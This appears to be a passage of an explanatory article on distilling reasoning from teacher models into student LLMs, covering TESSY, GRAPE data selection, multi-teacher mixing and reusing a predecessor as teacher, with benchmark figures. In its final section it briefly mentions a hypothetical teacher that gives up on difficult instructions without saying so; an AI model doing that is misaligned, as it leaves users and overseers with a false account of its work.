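The first part covers tokens that help solve the problem, such as code and numbers, and the second covers connecting phrases. Qwen tends to begin its reasoning with "Okay, let's see", while GPT-OSS begins with phrases like "We need to". If Qwen gives "We" a 1% chance, that one token adds 4.6 to the loss, about as much as 44 tokens that it gives a 90% chance each. Much of the training can therefore go toward changing how the student phrases its reasoning, which may disrupt reasoning that already worked.

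In TESSY, the student model, Qwen, writes the connecting phrases, and the teacher, GPT-OSS, writes the problem-solving. Qwen writes up to 20 tokens, and a small classifier cuts the text where the connecting phrase ends and problem-solving begins. GPT-OSS continues until another classifier detects the next connecting phrase, then Qwen takes over again. Qwen also writes the final answer. The teacher supplied as much as 78% of the tokens in the data, but Qwen could learn from them without adopting an unfamiliar style.

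Asking the teacher to imitate the student didn't work nearly as well. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-OSS a sample answer from Qwen and told it to write in that style. Its final answers looked very similar to Qwen's when people read them, but Qwen still got much worse after training on GPT-OSS's responses. The researchers suspect that the long reasoning before each answer kept the teacher's style.

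Other experiments in 2026 support the idea that an unfamiliar reasoning style causes the damage. Qwen models that trained on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions, but some got much worse at difficult mathematics, even when the teacher was stronger. Training them briefly on their own earlier answers to ordinary prompts usually restored most of the lost ability. The students therefore still knew the mathematics but were reasoning in a style they used badly.

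A developer seeding a new base model should face less of this problem, because the model has no established assistant's reasoning to disrupt. Huang and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B's base model on GPT-OSS's answers improved it, though it still finished about 11 points behind the released Qwen3-8B. TESSY's data still outperformed GPT-OSS's by 7 points on LiveCodeBench-Pro. GPT-OSS's answers also helped a Llama model that had trained only on R1's outputs, raising its OJBench score from 5.8 to 11.4.

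### Choosing answers the student can use

In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student, partly because the student learned to reason almost as briefly as Kimi-K3 without becoming as efficient. Kimi-K3 typically reasoned for 3,764 tokens and its student for 4,109. Qwen3.8, which taught the best student, used 7,850.

One test question shows how the shorter reasoning could lead a model to miss an instruction. The models had to play a grumpy neighbour who helps install a doorbell but gruffly brushes off personal questions. The user had lost a screw and asked whether the neighbour had one at home. Both teachers handled this correctly. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and gave practical advice, but missed the rule about personal questions. Qwen3.8's student followed that rule after using 408 tokens to check the rules one by one.

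A new teacher can also damage skills that the developer wasn't trying to change. GLM-5.2's student got better at answering questions about documents, but its score fell from 94.2 to 88.8 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and from 59.4 to 50.2 on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations.

One remedy is to let the student's own probabilities decide which answers to use. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, call their version GRAPE. For each prompt $x$, they collect a set $R$ of answers from several models and keep

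$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in R} \; p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

where $p_{\theta_0}$ is the probability that the base model gives to an answer before SFT. This needs no extra training, only one pass through each candidate answer.

In experiments on mathematics, logic and code, GRAPE outperformed training on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest teacher available, by as much as 13.8 points. The gain was smaller for some students, at 3.6 points for Mistral 7B and 2.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues also applied GRAPE to existing answers in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 training sets. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way beat the SFT version of Tülu 3 by 3.5 points with a third of the data and half as many epochs.

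GRAPE could work against a developer trying to keep the old model's style out of the new one. If the new base model's pretraining data included many of the old assistant's answers from the web, it may assign similar answers a higher probability, and GRAPE would then select them. Zhang and colleagues measured ability but not inherited style, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Mixing several teachers

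Using many teachers dilutes the habits of each one. If ten teachers each write a tenth of the data, a phrase that one of them uses in 20% of its answers, and the others never use, appears in 2% of answers overall. Using many teachers doesn't dilute a habit that all ten share, or a habit that appears only on one subject if a single teacher writes all the answers on that subject.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) built an assistant this way from the base model of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Their nine million SFT examples came from 17 public datasets, with answers generated by DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GPT-OSS and several other models. They used no teacher model of their own and commissioned no new human annotation.

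Zhipu had released its own assistant built on the same base model, so the two can be compared easily. Rufus-Air scored higher on every reported benchmark except creative writing, where it scored 53.0 against 60.3. On IFBench, another test of following instructions, it scored 76.9 against 33.6. Much of the improvement came from seven stages of RL after SFT, so the comparison doesn't show that mixed teachers are better than one. The creative writing score was only 38.6 before the last of those stages, which trained the model on human-style preferences. Chang and colleagues didn't measure whether the mixture reduced verbal tics, so this case doesn't test the expected benefit for inheritance.

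### The case for keeping the predecessor

The predecessor may be a better match for its successor than an outside teacher. TESSY's data beat data written by the teacher alone by 16.8 points when the teacher was GPT-OSS, but by only 1.1 points when the teacher was a larger Qwen model. Avoiding a mismatch in style therefore mattered much less when teacher and student came from the same family. A new base model may not resemble the old one, but a developer that reuses much of its pretraining text may get some of this benefit.

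The developer also knows its own assistant's faults better than an outside model's, because it has test results, user complaints and full reasoning records for the predecessor. An outside model may have problems nobody has looked for. Replacing a teacher known to apologize too much with one that gives up on difficult instructions without saying so would be a change for the worse.

Good traits can pass from teacher to student as easily as bad ones. Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding Qwen teacher made its students more careful when they were trained on its correct answers to ordinary technical questions. A developer could therefore improve one teacher and pass the improvement on to several models through data it already planned to generate, but it would still need to test each student.

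A developer can keep the predecessor as the teacher for subjects where its answers are good and use people or another model for the rest, as Google DeepMind did experimentally with the date prompts. This preserves more of the old assistant's useful behaviour than a complete break would, and limits how much of a new teacher's style the model picks up. The developer still has to find the prompts whose answers pass on the fault.
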